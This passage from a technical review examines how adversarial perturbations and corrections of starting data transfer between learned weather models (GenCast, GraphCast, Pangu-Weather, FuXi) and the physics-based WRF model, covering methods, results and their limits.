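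The guided method's advantage is less clear from the transfer ratios alone, because it depends on the perturbation's strength. GraphCast retains 66% of the strongest guided perturbation's effect and 48% of the weakest one's, compared with 50% of the attack's.

Part of that pattern may come from the scale, because no perturbation can remove more than all of the rain. The attack already removes nearly all of it in GenCast, and the stronger guided perturbations are approaching that limit, while GraphCast's rain could still be reduced further. If doubling a perturbation's strength squares the fraction of rain left (from a half to a quarter, for example), the logarithm of that fraction is the natural measure of the effect. On that measure, GraphCast's response is about 44% of GenCast's at every guided setting and only 22% for the attack. This is a rough calculation from averages over all the events,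 but it suggests that the methods do differ and that the apparent influence of strength comes mostly from the scale.

### What changed outside the box

The attack's side effects transferred much less than its intended effect. The attack changed rainfall across the rest of the world by a root-mean-square average of 1.6 mm in GenCast and 0.19 mm in GraphCast, almost 90% less. For the strongest guided perturbation, the figure fell from 0.34 to 0.20 mm. GraphCast's smoother rain forecasts probably account for some of both drops, but they cannot easily explain why the drop was so much larger for the attack. Most of the attack's effect on rainfall elsewhere seems to have been specific to GenCast.

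The two methods therefore look much more alike in GraphCast than in GenCast. At a strength of 7,500, the guided perturbation has almost exactly the same side effects in GraphCast as the attack and removes slightly more rain.

The results varied between storms, which the averages don't show. In the examples that Ueyama and colleagues show, the attack reduced GraphCast's rain in India and Brazil but had too little effect on a typhoon in Japan. The guided perturbation partly reduced the typhoon's rain. They point out that learned models often predict different amounts of typhoon rain even from unaltered starting data.

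### How far the result can be trusted

The 81% success rate overstates how well the attack transferred to GraphCast. Ueyama and colleagues selected events that GenCast had forecast well but did not require the same of GraphCast. The published rates all match fractions of 362 grid points for GenCast and 214 for GraphCast, so GraphCast's unaltered forecasts apparently reached the threshold at far fewer points. Where a forecast is barely above the threshold, even a modest reduction counts as a success.

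The conversion between the models introduces another uncertainty. Ueyama and colleagues report giving GraphCast two states 12 hours apart instead of six hours apart, which would make it overestimate how fast the weather was changing. The forecasts with and without the perturbation both have this error, so comparing them is still fair, but GraphCast may respond differently to a perturbation when its inputs are so unlike its training data.

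The experiment had no random control, which it needed more than most experiments do. Each box covers an area where the forecast rain was extreme, so almost any disturbance that moves or weakens the storm will reduce the rain inside it. Random noise could therefore also reduce the rain on average. That reduction would probably be small after only 12 hours, but without a control we can't tell how much of the 48% reduction in GraphCast came from the optimisation.

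They also did not compute the perturbation that would affect GraphCast most, although the model's code allows it, so it is unclear how close the perturbation from GenCast came to the largest possible effect.

The experiment covers only the removal of rain over 12 hours. Most of the attacks by Imgrund and colleagues fabricated extreme weather in forecasts two days ahead. The two models' forecasts have more time to diverge over two days, so transfer may well be weaker.

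### Does poor transfer show that a perturbation is unphysical?

Ueyama and colleagues use transfer to GraphCast as one of three checks on whether a perturbation is physically plausible. They reason that a perturbation with no effect in GraphCast must be specific to GenCast and therefore unphysical. That does not follow, because GraphCast may lack a sensitivity that GenCast has learned correctly, or the unusual spacing of GraphCast's inputs may have weakened the response.

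Their results do not fit the rule very well either. The attack looks implausible on the other two checks. It makes its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. It also drives GenCast's internal values far from those it produces for real weather. In some forecasts the rain vanishes, whereas the guided method moves some of it to neighbouring areas, as one would expect of a real storm. Yet the attack keeps half its effect in GraphCast. The weakest guided perturbation keeps slightly less, although it disturbs the forecast least and stays closest to real weather. The order of the transfer ratios matches that of the other checks only if one corrects for the ceiling, as in the calculation with logarithms.

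The check on GenCast's internal calculations is also somewhat circular. In the guided method, GenCast corrects the map during generation, so its internal calculations will naturally look more typical for the resulting map than for one produced by an attack. Transfer to GraphCast is a more independent test in this respect.

Successful transfer between these two models is weak evidence of a real sensitivity. Google DeepMind developed both and trained both on ERA5. Both do their main calculation on a mesh made by repeatedly dividing the faces of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and then convert the result back to the ordinary grid. They differ in the type of network that works on the mesh and the length of their time steps, and only GenCast uses random noise. The part of the attack that transferred could therefore come from errors in ERA5 or from the mesh, but not from GenCast's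 way of refining noise. The ratio would probably be lower than 0.50 for a target with less in common with GenCast, such as Pangu-Weather.

Ueyama and colleagues agree that a physics-based model would be a stricter test, but they warn that it would not be simple. Such a model needs starting data in which wind, temperature and pressure are in balance, and it may quickly damp a perturbation that upsets this balance. Their perturbation probably upsets it, because it changes the temperature without changing the height of the pressure surfaces, which in the real atmosphere depends on the temperature of the air below. If the perturbation failed in a physics-based model, the cause might be this imbalance rather than a flaw in what GenCast has learned.

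### Attacks without a transfer test

None of the other published attacks described here was tested for transfer between weather models. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet by altering only surface temperature, and in one version only over South America. Their perturbations were between a tenth and just over half the size of random noise that barely affects FourCastNet's forecasts. They name GraphCast and Pangu-Weather as models to study in future. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, concentrated their changes in the finest details of the starting data, where they are hardest to notice. They attacked a small regional model and a version of FourCastNet that they had retrained on a very coarse grid. Random noise produced forecasts far from the false ones they wanted, but they ran each perturbation only on the model for which they had computed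 it. Changes to fine detail might transfer especially badly, since learned models tend to damp them. The cyclone-track attack by Deng and colleagues used GraphCast alone. They call their method "model-agnostic", meaning that one could repeat the search on another model, not that the same perturbation would work there. This method and FABLE let individual values change by as much as 2.5 or 3 standard deviations, far more than the attack on GenCast allows. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, steered cyclones in the operational version of GraphCast. The altered forecasts had unrealistically smooth wind and temperature patterns, even when they attacked a fine-tuned version that normally represents small features much better.

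## Corrected starting states moved from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather

Vonich and Hakim use the same gradient method as an attacker, but to improve the forecast. They compute corrections to GraphCast's starting data, then start Pangu-Weather from the corrected data. They did this for 732 start times, more than three times as many cases as in the rainstorm experiment with GenCast. Pangu-Weather also differs more from GraphCast in design than GenCast does.

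### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021 a heatwave broke temperature records across the north-western United States and western Canada. Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) report in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty* that both the IFS and learned models could forecast it accurately less than a week ahead. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) looked for starting data that would have let GraphCast forecast the heatwave ten days ahead. They report that their correction cut the ten-day error by 85% overall and by more than 90% over the Pacific Northwest.

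Pangu-Weather improved by a similar amount when it started from the same corrected data. Vonich and Hakim concluded that errors specific to GraphCast played little part in the correction. Removing the small-scale parts of the perturbation made little difference, so the search probably did not rely on fine noise that only GraphCast responds to.

That would put the transfer ratio close to 1, but only for a single event that was unusually hard to forecast. If the starting data contained a large error, every model that used the data would forecast poorly, and correcting the error would help all of the models. The starting data may contain less error to correct on an ordinary day.

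Miyawaki and colleagues then tried the corrected data in eight AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They also tried a starting state from the one member of a 250-member IFS ensemble that had forecast the heatwave 12 days ahead. Accuracy varied widely among the eight models, so others may not benefit as much as Pangu-Weather did.

Miyawaki and colleagues also ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts with NeuralGCM, a Google model that solves equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for the rest. Several starting states led to accurate long-range forecasts. They cannot all have matched the real atmosphere, and the team suspects that some worked because an error in the starting data cancelled an error in the model.

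Meteorologists met this problem in the 1990s, when they used adjoint models to find the change to the analysis that would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast. They called the result "key analysis errors". As Vonich and Hakim recount, later work showed that the result depended heavily on the measure of error. Different measures gave very different perturbations that improved the forecast about equally. The perturbations also often made the first 12 hours worse, whereas a real correction to the analysis should improve the forecast from the start.

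### 732 start times in 2020

The 62% and 21% figures given earlier come from the larger study, *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the first version of the paper later called *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Vonich and Hakim used the 1° version of GraphCast and corrected the starting states of two forecasts for every day of 2020, a year outside the model's training data.

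The quantity they minimised, L, is the same error measure that GraphCast's developers used in training. It is the average, over all forecast steps, grid points and variables, of

s · w · a · (forecast − ERA5)²

where a is the area of the grid cell, w is a weight for the height in the atmosphere, and s puts variables with different units on a common scale. Each round of the search moves the starting data a small step against the gradient of L. An attacker who wanted the worst possible forecast would step in the opposite direction.

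A search for better starting data can easily get stuck when the forecast is long, because beyond about five days the error depends on the starting data in a very irregular way. Vonich and Hakim therefore optimised the starting data for a short forecast first. They began the next search from the result, using a forecast two days longer, and repeated this up to 14 days. Longer forecasts required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so for 61 of the dates they switched to 64-bit numbers and reached 32 days, where they ran out of memory.

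By day ten, the corrections had reduced GraphCast's error by 86% on average, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. In the 61 longer optimisations, the error at day 15 was about the same as an ordinary forecast's at day five. Meteorologists often call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. The corrected forecasts met that standard for 27.5 days, and the correlation remained statistically significant until day 33.

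The limit for such forecasts is usually estimated at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim took their result as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable for longer, though in November 2026 they wrote that overfitting makes this interpretation less certain.

Pangu-Weather gained much less than GraphCast. Its improvement in Z500 peaked on day four at 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, giving a transfer ratio of 0.34. Converted to root-mean-square error, the reductions are roughly 11% and 38%, and the ratio is 0.29. The comparison is a little uneven because Vonich and Hakim report GraphCast's figure as a reduction in the loss, which covers all variables, and Pangu-Weather's for Z500 alone.

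The ratio also falls with lead time. After day four, GraphCast's gain was still growing while Pangu-Weather's shrank, so by day ten the ratio must have been below 21/86, or 0.24. Individual results varied widely around the averages, and some corrections made Pangu-Weather's forecast worse, while the best reduced its error by 60% at day ten.

### What the corrections change

Averaged over the year, the corrections strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at height and sinks in the subtropics. They warm and moisten the tropical rain belt and add rising motion there, while drying the subtropics and making the air there sink faster. The main features appear in both summer and winter.

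This could be a real correction to ERA5. Vonich and Hakim cite research that found ERA5's winds of this type too weak, and balloon measurements suggesting that ERA5 underestimates the high-level flow towards the poles. But they accept that the pattern could also reflect GraphCast's own biases. The triangular mesh on which GraphCast does its calculations is faintly visible in maps of how much the corrections vary, so GraphCast's design has at least partly shaped them.

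The scoring is another reason for doubt. Vonich and Hakim judged the forecasts against ERA5, whose Hadley circulation would also be too weak on the later dates. A forecast that started with the right circulation and kept it would then move away from ERA5 in the tropics. It seems at least as likely that the circulation weakens during GraphCast's forecasts and that the search compensates by making it too strong at the start.

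Vonich and Hakim repeated the optimisation for twelve dates, using MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of past weather, as both the starting data and the reference. The errors again fell sharply, so the method does not need ERA5 as the starting data or reference. But GraphCast had been trained on ERA5, and the optimisation could compensate for GraphCast's errors with either dataset.

The Hadley pattern probably matters little for transfer, because it explains very little of the improvement. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, GraphCast's error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date. For temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, the average correction is 0.04 °C, but individual corrections typically differ from it by 0.33 °C. For Z500, the average is 0.6 metres and the typical difference is 5 metres. The corrections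 for temperature, wind and height also change quickly, losing most of their resemblance to earlier ones within 1 to 1.5 days.

### Why Pangu-Weather gains less

Vonich and Hakim give several reasons for the weak transfer. Pangu-Weather has its own biases, so a correction that offsets GraphCast's will not suit it. They also cite the conversion losses described earlier, from the finer grid and the missing inputs. Losing the second input time may matter most, because it held half of the optimised data.

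The heatwave study suggests that conversion losses are not the whole explanation. Pangu-Weather lacked the same inputs there and still improved about as much as GraphCast, which would be hard to explain if dropping those inputs always removed two-thirds of the benefit. But the loss from conversion may vary from case to case, and one heatwave is not enough to estimate how large it usually is.

The corrections' sensitivity to small changes may also help explain why Pangu-Weather's gain shrinks after day four, even if both models represent the atmosphere well. The need for 64-bit arithmetic suggests that rounding can spoil a correction for the fourth week. If so, interpolating the correction to another grid could spoil it too, as could a small difference in how the second model takes its first step. The corrections tested in Pangu-Weather covered only 14 days, but the later part of their benefit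 probably depends on similarly fine detail.

In the first version of their paper, Vonich and Hakim took the 62% and 21% as a crude sign that the corrections contain about twice as much model error as error in the starting data. This assumes that everything that fails to transfer, including conversion losses, comes from GraphCast's faults, and that everything that does transfer comes from a better analysis. In the later version, they drop the 2:1 estimate and say that the true best analysis is unknown and that the balance between the two kinds of error varies with the weather.

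### Corrections as evidence about attacks

If ERA5 puts a low-pressure system in slightly the wrong place, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both start with that error, so moving the system to the right place should help both. This reason to expect transfer doesn't apply to attacks, which add a new error. An attack on one model will transfer to the other only if both respond to that error in the same way.

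Vonich and Hakim considered whether their corrections might be a kind of adversarial attack on GraphCast, and give several reasons to think not. One is that attacks maximise an error, while their method minimises one. This does not distinguish the two, because an attacker who wants a particular false forecast also minimises an error, the distance from that forecast.

Vonich and Hakim's stronger argument is that a 14-day correction has to fit 56 successive states of the whole atmosphere. The search can adjust about 10.8 million input values to match some 300 million target values, although many of the target values are closely related. An attack on the wind over one city can adjust just as many inputs but has to change only one output value, so it can more easily exploit a quirk of the source model. Vonich and Hakim also started one search from randomly chosen past weather rather than the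 correct day's, and it still arrived at nearly the same correction. However, the 56 states constrain the search only through GraphCast, so a persistent fault in GraphCast can still shape the result.

Corrections are also larger than the attacks on GenCast. Vonich and Hakim set no size limit on their corrections, which are about as large as the ordinary error in an analysis. Even on the more generous reading of their limit, Imgrund and colleagues allowed attacks only about 7% as large as the typical error of a short forecast. If weather models behave like the image classifiers that Crawford and colleagues tested, a barely visible attack could transfer less well than a correction.

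All of this suggests that attacks should transfer less well, but the score for a correction may not reflect how much the target's forecast changed. Suppose Pangu-Weather's uncorrected forecast is off by 10 units. A perturbation that moves it 5 units straight towards the truth reduces the mean squared error by 75%. One that moves it 5 units at right angles to that direction increases the error by 25%, although it changes the forecast just as much. Pangu-Weather's forecasts could therefore have changed much more than an average gain of 21% suggests. Those changes would not help to improve a forecast, but they might be enough for an attacker to spoil one.

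An attack can also exploit a real instability. Sometimes a small shift in the jet stream determines whether a hurricane heads out to sea or turns towards land, and any model that represents this correctly will respond to the shift. Researchers who study worst cases deliberately search for such instabilities. In *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2026) optimised NeuralGCM's starting data to make the 2021 heatwave worse, and reached temperatures 3.7 °C above the hottest of 75 ordinary ensemble forecasts.

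Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did something similar with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in 2022. They searched for a small change that would bring the storm to the US coast two days later, near where Hurricane Sandy had made landfall in 2012. Like an attack, this pushes the forecast towards a damaging event that did not happen, but it is not an attack because nobody is meant to believe the forecast.

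The perturbation was computed on the 2.8° version of NeuralGCM. It turned the storm west and lowered its central pressure to 919 hPa, from 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. When the 1.4° and 0.7° versions, whose neural networks had been trained separately, were run from the same altered data, the storm arrived within one coarse grid cell of the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. Assuming all three versions would have given 976 hPa without the perturbation, the transfer ratios for pressure are 0.86 and 0.82.

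None of 1,000 random temperature perturbations of similar size produced anything like this storm. The mechanism also makes physical sense. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, mainly to a trough in the jet stream that then merged with the hurricane, much as one did with Sandy. The altered trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons had recorded nearby at that time of year, so the event would be rare but perhaps not impossible.

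The three versions of NeuralGCM share their equations for air motion, their general design and their training on ERA5, so moving starting states between them is an easier test than moving them from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather. Even the finest version is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane properly. Hakim and Agrawal recommend testing a high-resolution physics-based model next.

Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack on GenCast kept half of its effect on rainfall in GraphCast, while the corrections kept only a third of theirs in Pangu-Weather (a ratio of 0.34). This does not show that attacks transfer better, because GenCast and GraphCast are closely related and the forecast covered only 12 hours. Still, it means that 0.34 is not a safe upper limit for attacks. It is not a lower limit either, because an attack need not contain any real improvement to the analysis.

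The corrections support the narrower conclusion that starting data optimised on GraphCast can shift Pangu-Weather's forecasts in the intended direction for days, even after the conversion has discarded half of the optimised data. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that data designed to mislead GraphCast would leave Pangu-Weather unaffected. Measuring the effect would require optimising starting data for the same 732 start times to make GraphCast's forecasts wrong, then running Pangu-Weather from that data.

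## Accepting only changes that help both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather

Corrections to the starting data computed with GraphCast keep only about a third of their benefit in Pangu-Weather, perhaps because they partly compensate for GraphCast's errors instead of fixing errors in the data. In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two effects. They let the search adjust GraphCast as well as the starting data, and kept a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The resulting corrections improved the two models' forecasts by much more similar amounts, but mainly because GraphCast gained less from them.

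The experiments run ten-day forecasts from 36 start times, at noon UTC on the 1st, 10th and 20th of each month in 2017. As before, the changes are corrections rather than attacks, and ERA5 supplies both the starting data and the reference.

### Two ways to remove the same error

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, a paper on learned data assimilation, approximate the growth of forecast error as

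error after t days ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δ)t)

where λ is the atmosphere's own rate of error growth, which doubles an error about once a day, and δ is the extra growth caused by faults in the model. Suppose those faults speed up the growth by a fifth. The error at day five is then twice what a perfect model would give, exactly as if the starting data had been twice as wrong. At day one the two cases differ, because the faulty model has added only 15% to the error while the worse starting data have doubled it.

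The shape of the error curve is not enough to identify the cause of an improvement. Optimisation mostly reduces the starting errors that grow fastest, so even a correction that truly repairs the starting data can help the forecast more at day ten than at day one, as a better model would.

Physics-based forecasting has the same problem. Standard 4D-Var treats the model as perfect and fits the observations only by changing the starting state. *Improving the handling of model bias in data assimilation* (Laloyaux and Bonavita, 2020) describes a looser form that also adds a small correction at every time step. ECMWF's first version, in use from 2009, treated model errors and starting errors as having similar spatial scales, so it could not separate the two. A revised version treated model errors as broad and slow to change, and starting errors as smaller in scale and short-lived. It cut temperature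 biases in the stratosphere by up to half, but ECMWF initially used it only there. The separation depends on the two kinds of error having different scales.

Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast using low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for large language models. The method leaves a network's original weight matrices (tables of fitted parameters) unchanged and adds a correction to each one, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Training fits only these two matrices, which hold far fewer numbers than the original.

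Vonich and Hakim applied such corrections to 64 matrices in the central part of GraphCast and fitted them separately for each start date. The version they used in most experiments has about 180,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 10.8 million in the starting data. Over the ten days, GraphCast's error fell by

- 79% when they adjusted only the starting data,
- 76% when they adjusted only the weights,
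- 80% when they adjusted both.

A search will remove most of the forecast error whether it can change only the starting data or only the model. A close fit to the later weather is therefore no evidence that the error came from the part the search changed.

A correction to a single matrix, with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, reduced the day-ten error by 71%. The same correction made the six-hour forecast slightly worse, so it probably steered the forecast towards the known outcome rather than repairing a real fault in GraphCast. A real repair should also improve forecasts for other dates, which could be tested by applying each date's weight correction to the other 35.

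Vonich and Hakim then fitted a separate weight correction for each of the ten forecast days, and the error fell by 87%. They cannot say how much of this reduction is physically meaningful and how much is overfitting to the particular weather of those ten days. They have the same doubt about the simpler methods, so they are now less sure of their earlier claim about 30-day predictability.

The size of the earlier corrections is another reason for caution. In the 732-case study, they typically changed Z500 by about 5 metres. According to Gupta and colleagues, ECMWF's operational analysis differs from ERA5 by only about 2.5 metres. They warn that this difference probably understates ERA5's true error, because the two analyses use much the same observations and similar models. Still, corrections twice that size may well do more than fix errors in ERA5.

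### Shifting the correction from the model to the data

When the search can adjust both, a penalty on the size of each change controls how it divides the work. Vonich and Hakim minimised

forecast error + 0.3e^(−ρ/2) × S_data + 0.3e^(ρ/2) × S_weights

together with a small penalty on fine-grained noise. S_data and S_weights are the squared sizes of the two changes, each divided by its value in a search without size penalties for the same date. At ρ = 20 the factor on the weights is about 6,600, so nearly all of the correction goes into the starting data. At ρ = −20 nearly all of it goes into the weights.

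They tried eleven values of ρ and then tested the changed starting data separately, in the original GraphCast and in Pangu-Weather. The table shows the average reduction in root-mean-square Z500 error over days one to ten.

| ρ | GraphCast, both changes | GraphCast, changed data only | Pangu-Weather, changed data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 74% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0 | about 80% | 29% | 8% |
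| 20 | 77% | 75% | 13% |

The combined result hardly depends on ρ, so the quality of GraphCast's forecast is no reason to prefer one division over another. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = 20, GraphCast's gain from the starting data rises by 46 percentage points, while Pangu-Weather's rises by only 5. Most of what the search adds to the starting data in this range therefore helps only GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim expected Pangu-Weather to do best at some middle value of ρ, where changes to the weights could correct GraphCast's faults and leave a cleaner correction in the starting data. That happened only at day one and, more weakly, at day two. From day three onwards, Pangu-Weather gained most when the whole correction was in the starting data. The penalties weight one kind of change more heavily than the other, but no term in the sum favours correcting an error at its source.

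The transfer ratio falls from 0.28 at ρ = 0 to 0.17 at ρ = 20, but part of the higher ratio may come from an artificially low figure for GraphCast. At ρ = 0 the search had fitted the starting data to work with altered weights, and testing the data without those weights lowers GraphCast's score. The changes to the data and the weights depend strongly on each other. At ρ = −4 their separate gains add up to 41%, but together they achieve 79%. The fall in the ratio therefore does not establish that smaller corrections transfer better, which would be the opposite of what Crawford and colleagues found for image classifiers.

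### How the gate works

Since the forecast error alone could not settle the division, Vonich and Hakim brought in Pangu-Weather as a check. They removed the size penalties and gave each start date 400 rounds of optimisation. In each round, the computer

1. runs GraphCast from the current starting data and computes the gradient for both the data and the weights,
2. proposes a small change to each,
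3. converts the newly changed starting data into Pangu-Weather's format and runs that model for ten days in one-day steps,
4. adds up the root-mean-square Z500 error for days one to ten and compares it with the best total so far.

What happens next depends on which forecasts have improved.

| GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Change to starting data | Change to GraphCast's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | better | kept | discarded |
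| better | not better | discarded | kept |
| not better | better | discarded | discarded |
| not better | not better | discarded | discarded |

The weight corrections fit only GraphCast, so they are never applied to Pangu-Weather. An adjustment that helps only GraphCast can be made to its weights but not to the starting data, because changes to the starting data must help both models.

The search tried to improve GraphCast's forecast over five days for the first 200 rounds and over ten days for the remaining 200. Pangu-Weather ran for ten days in every round, so that a change with delayed harmful effects would fail the check even in the first 200 rounds. The table shows how often each outcome occurred.

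| Stage | Starting data changed | Weights changed | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day window | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Ten-day window | 10% | 22% | 68% |

For a typical date, the search accepted only about 54 of the 400 proposed changes to the starting data. Most searches eventually stalled, with little or no further benefit to Pangu-Weather.

These rates are weak evidence of how similar the two models are. With tiny steps, even a change unrelated to Pangu-Weather's errors would improve its forecast about half the time. Vonich and Hakim took fairly large steps and compared each result with the best so far, which makes acceptance rarer as the search goes on. In some of their trials, a gentler schedule reduced the stalling but produced no significant further improvement.

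### What the gate changed

The results below are again average reductions in Z500 error over days one to ten. GraphCast's 79% reduction matches the figure from the first experiment by coincidence, because that experiment measured squared error over all variables.

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data, without the gate | 79% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Starting data, with the gate | 31% | 21% | 0.68 |
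| Starting data and weights, with the gate | 75% | not applicable | not applicable |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. Nearly nine-tenths of the reduction came from GraphCast's loss of 48 points, and the rest from Pangu-Weather's gain of 7. For some dates, the gated starting data helped Pangu-Weather more than GraphCast, which never happened without the gate.

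A weaker correction would also narrow the gap, so the narrower gap alone doesn't show that the gate selected changes that suit both models. The weighting experiment offers a rough comparison. At ρ = 0, the changed starting data improved GraphCast by 29%, almost the same as with the gate, but improved Pangu-Weather by only 8%, compared with 21% with the gate. The two searches differed in other ways, including the number of rounds, but the difference for Pangu-Weather is large enough to suggest that the gate did select such changes.

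However, stopping the ordinary search at the right moment can work just as well. Without the gate, Pangu-Weather's forecast improves at first but can then get worse as the search continues to fit GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim took the ungated starting data from the round that was best for Pangu-Weather, those data beat the gated data on half of the 36 dates. The 14% is therefore partly a result of the ungated search running too long. The gate was more consistent in bringing the two models' gains closer together, which it did on every date.

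The weight correction restored most of what GraphCast had lost, bringing its gain back to 75%. Vonich and Hakim interpret this as the gate having moved the compensation for GraphCast's faults from the starting data into the weights. But when they applied the weight correction to the original ERA5 data, it improved the forecast by only 7% at day one and made it 9% worse at day five. It works only with the starting data that the search fitted alongside it. The correction therefore looks more like a second set of adjustments for improving one particular forecast than a description of GraphCast's faults, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that it may be a source of overfitting.

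### How much agreement between the two models proves

Some of the agreement comes from the method itself, because the search kept only changes that reduced Pangu-Weather's Z500 error over ten days, and the final score is that same error on the same dates. The 21% is therefore not an independent test of transfer, whereas the ungated 14% is. A third model not used in the selection could provide an independent test.

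Selection probably does not account for the whole 21%. Every proposed change comes from GraphCast's gradient, and Pangu-Weather is used only to accept or reject changes, at most 400 times for each date. Accepting or rejecting random changes to millions of values would hardly improve a forecast in so few rounds. GraphCast's gradient must therefore contain directions that also help Pangu-Weather, as the ungated result already implied.

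The more serious weakness is that the gate can accept changes that compensate for an error both models share. Ennis, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Up the Heat*, examined forecasts of 60 heatwaves in the United States. On average, the forecasts from both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were too cold before and during the heatwaves in every season, except that Pangu-Weather's were too warm before winter heatwaves. If both models cool the air too much as a heatwave approaches, starting data that are slightly too warm will improve both forecasts. The gate would accept this change even though it makes the analysis less accurate.

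Such errors may well come from the training data. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) found that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet predicted northern winter land temperatures for 2020–2025 that resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Their two-day forecasts were too cold by an average of 0.26 °C and 0.35 °C, respectively. Some of this bias may come from starting the forecasts with US weather service data but comparing them with ERA5. But the bias was strongest on the hottest days, which are rarer in the older training data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also found that most learned models grew colder in the middle of the atmosphere during their forecasts. The exception was the German weather service's model, which was not trained on ERA5 and would therefore be a good choice for a second gate.

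The gate may also reject real improvements. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that GraphCast and three other learned models forecast worse from other analyses than from ERA5. The paper attributes the difference to the models' familiarity with ERA5, not to ERA5's greater accuracy. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Canadian and US learned models, which forecast better from ECMWF's analyses and had been trained on ECMWF data. If GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both forecast better from data that resemble ERA5, the gate could reject a correction that makes the data more accurate but less like ERA5.

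The choice of year is a smaller problem. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained Pangu-Weather on ERA5 data through 2017, so all 36 test dates lie within its training period. The version of GraphCast used here had trained only up to 2015. This difference may be one reason Pangu-Weather's uncorrected forecasts were better. Dates in 2018 or 2020 would have been new to both models.

Only a comparison with observations would show whether the gated starting data are closer to the real atmosphere. Gupta and colleagues did a similar test of their own learned analyses by scoring six-hour forecasts against direct measurements, such as those from weather balloons, before the forecast model's errors had much time to grow. Corrections made in hindsight need a stricter test, because the search has already fitted them to ERA5 for the following ten days, and ERA5 incorporates many of the same measurements.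 The fairest comparison would use start-time observations that ECMWF left out of ERA5.

An attacker could use the same gate to keep only changes that push both models towards the same false forecast. The attacker would need to be able to run the second model, but would not need its gradient. Vonich and Hakim tested the gate only on corrections, and it raised the effect on Pangu-Weather only from 14% to 21%. The smaller gap between the models could help an attacker more than the larger effect, because a forecaster who compared the two would see less disagreement.

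## Typhoon perturbations moved from FuXi to the physics-based WRF model

WRF has no training data, so it is a stricter test of transfer than a second model trained on ERA5. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on FuXi for 12 typhoons and added them to WRF's initial conditions. In the storm it examined most closely, the perturbation moved the predicted position on day five by more than 1,400 km in both models.

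Pu and colleagues were looking for the CNOP, the error of limited size that grows most over the forecast period, rather than trying to attack or correct the forecast. Such searches normally use a physics-based model and its adjoint, and for typhoons they have mostly covered less than 48 hours because each round takes so much computation. FuXi is fast enough to extend the search to five days. The team tried the perturbations in WRF because the result would be of little use to meteorologists if it reflected a peculiarity of FuXi.

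### The search in FuXi

In the notation used earlier, with M as the five-day forecast, the problem is to

maximise ‖M(x + d) − M(x)‖ near the typhoon, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

"Near the typhoon" means a 10° by 10° box around the storm's position on day five in the unaltered forecast. The change d can lie anywhere between the equator and 60°N and between 100°E and 180°E, about a tenth of the Earth's surface. A storm track is a list of positions and has no usable gradient, so Pu and colleagues maximised the difference in energy inside the box instead, because the winds and temperatures there change a great deal if the typhoon moves.

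Both sizes are measured as total dry energy, the average over area and depth of

½ [u² + v² + (c/T₀) T² + R T₀ (p/p₀)²]

Here u and v are the differences in eastward and northward wind, T is the difference in temperature and p the difference in surface pressure. The constants c (the heat capacity of air), R (its gas constant), T₀ = 270 K and p₀ = 1,000 hPa convert the temperature and pressure terms to units of squared wind speed. A temperature difference of 1 °C counts as much as a wind difference of 1.9 metres per second.

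Pu and colleagues set the limit e at 0.4 m²/s², close to the estimated error of an analysis. If wind and temperature contributed equally, the typical changes would be about 0.6 m/s in wind and 0.33 °C in temperature. They changed only these two variables, from about the 925 hPa level upwards. They left out humidity because learned models still represent moist processes poorly, and surface values because they depend strongly on the sea below.

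Each search began with a random perturbation and ran for 200 rounds. Each round filtered the gradient to remove all detail finer than about 200 km, then used the result to update the perturbation. FuXi's grid points are about 25 km apart, but a weather model generally represents features properly only if they are at least about seven times as wide as its grid spacing.

Pu and colleagues ran WRF on a 15 km grid covering roughly the region in which the starting data could change. WRF advanced one minute at a time, so it took 7,200 steps to reach day five, whereas FuXi takes 20.

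### Typhoon Chanthu

In September 2021, Typhoon Chanthu travelled north-west towards Taiwan and then curved north. The unaltered forecasts from both FuXi and WRF stayed within 100 km of its real track for five days.

The perturbation extends from the storm's core to more than 2,000 km away, mostly in the lower and middle atmosphere. Pu and colleagues identify several parts that push the typhoon west or hold it back from the north:

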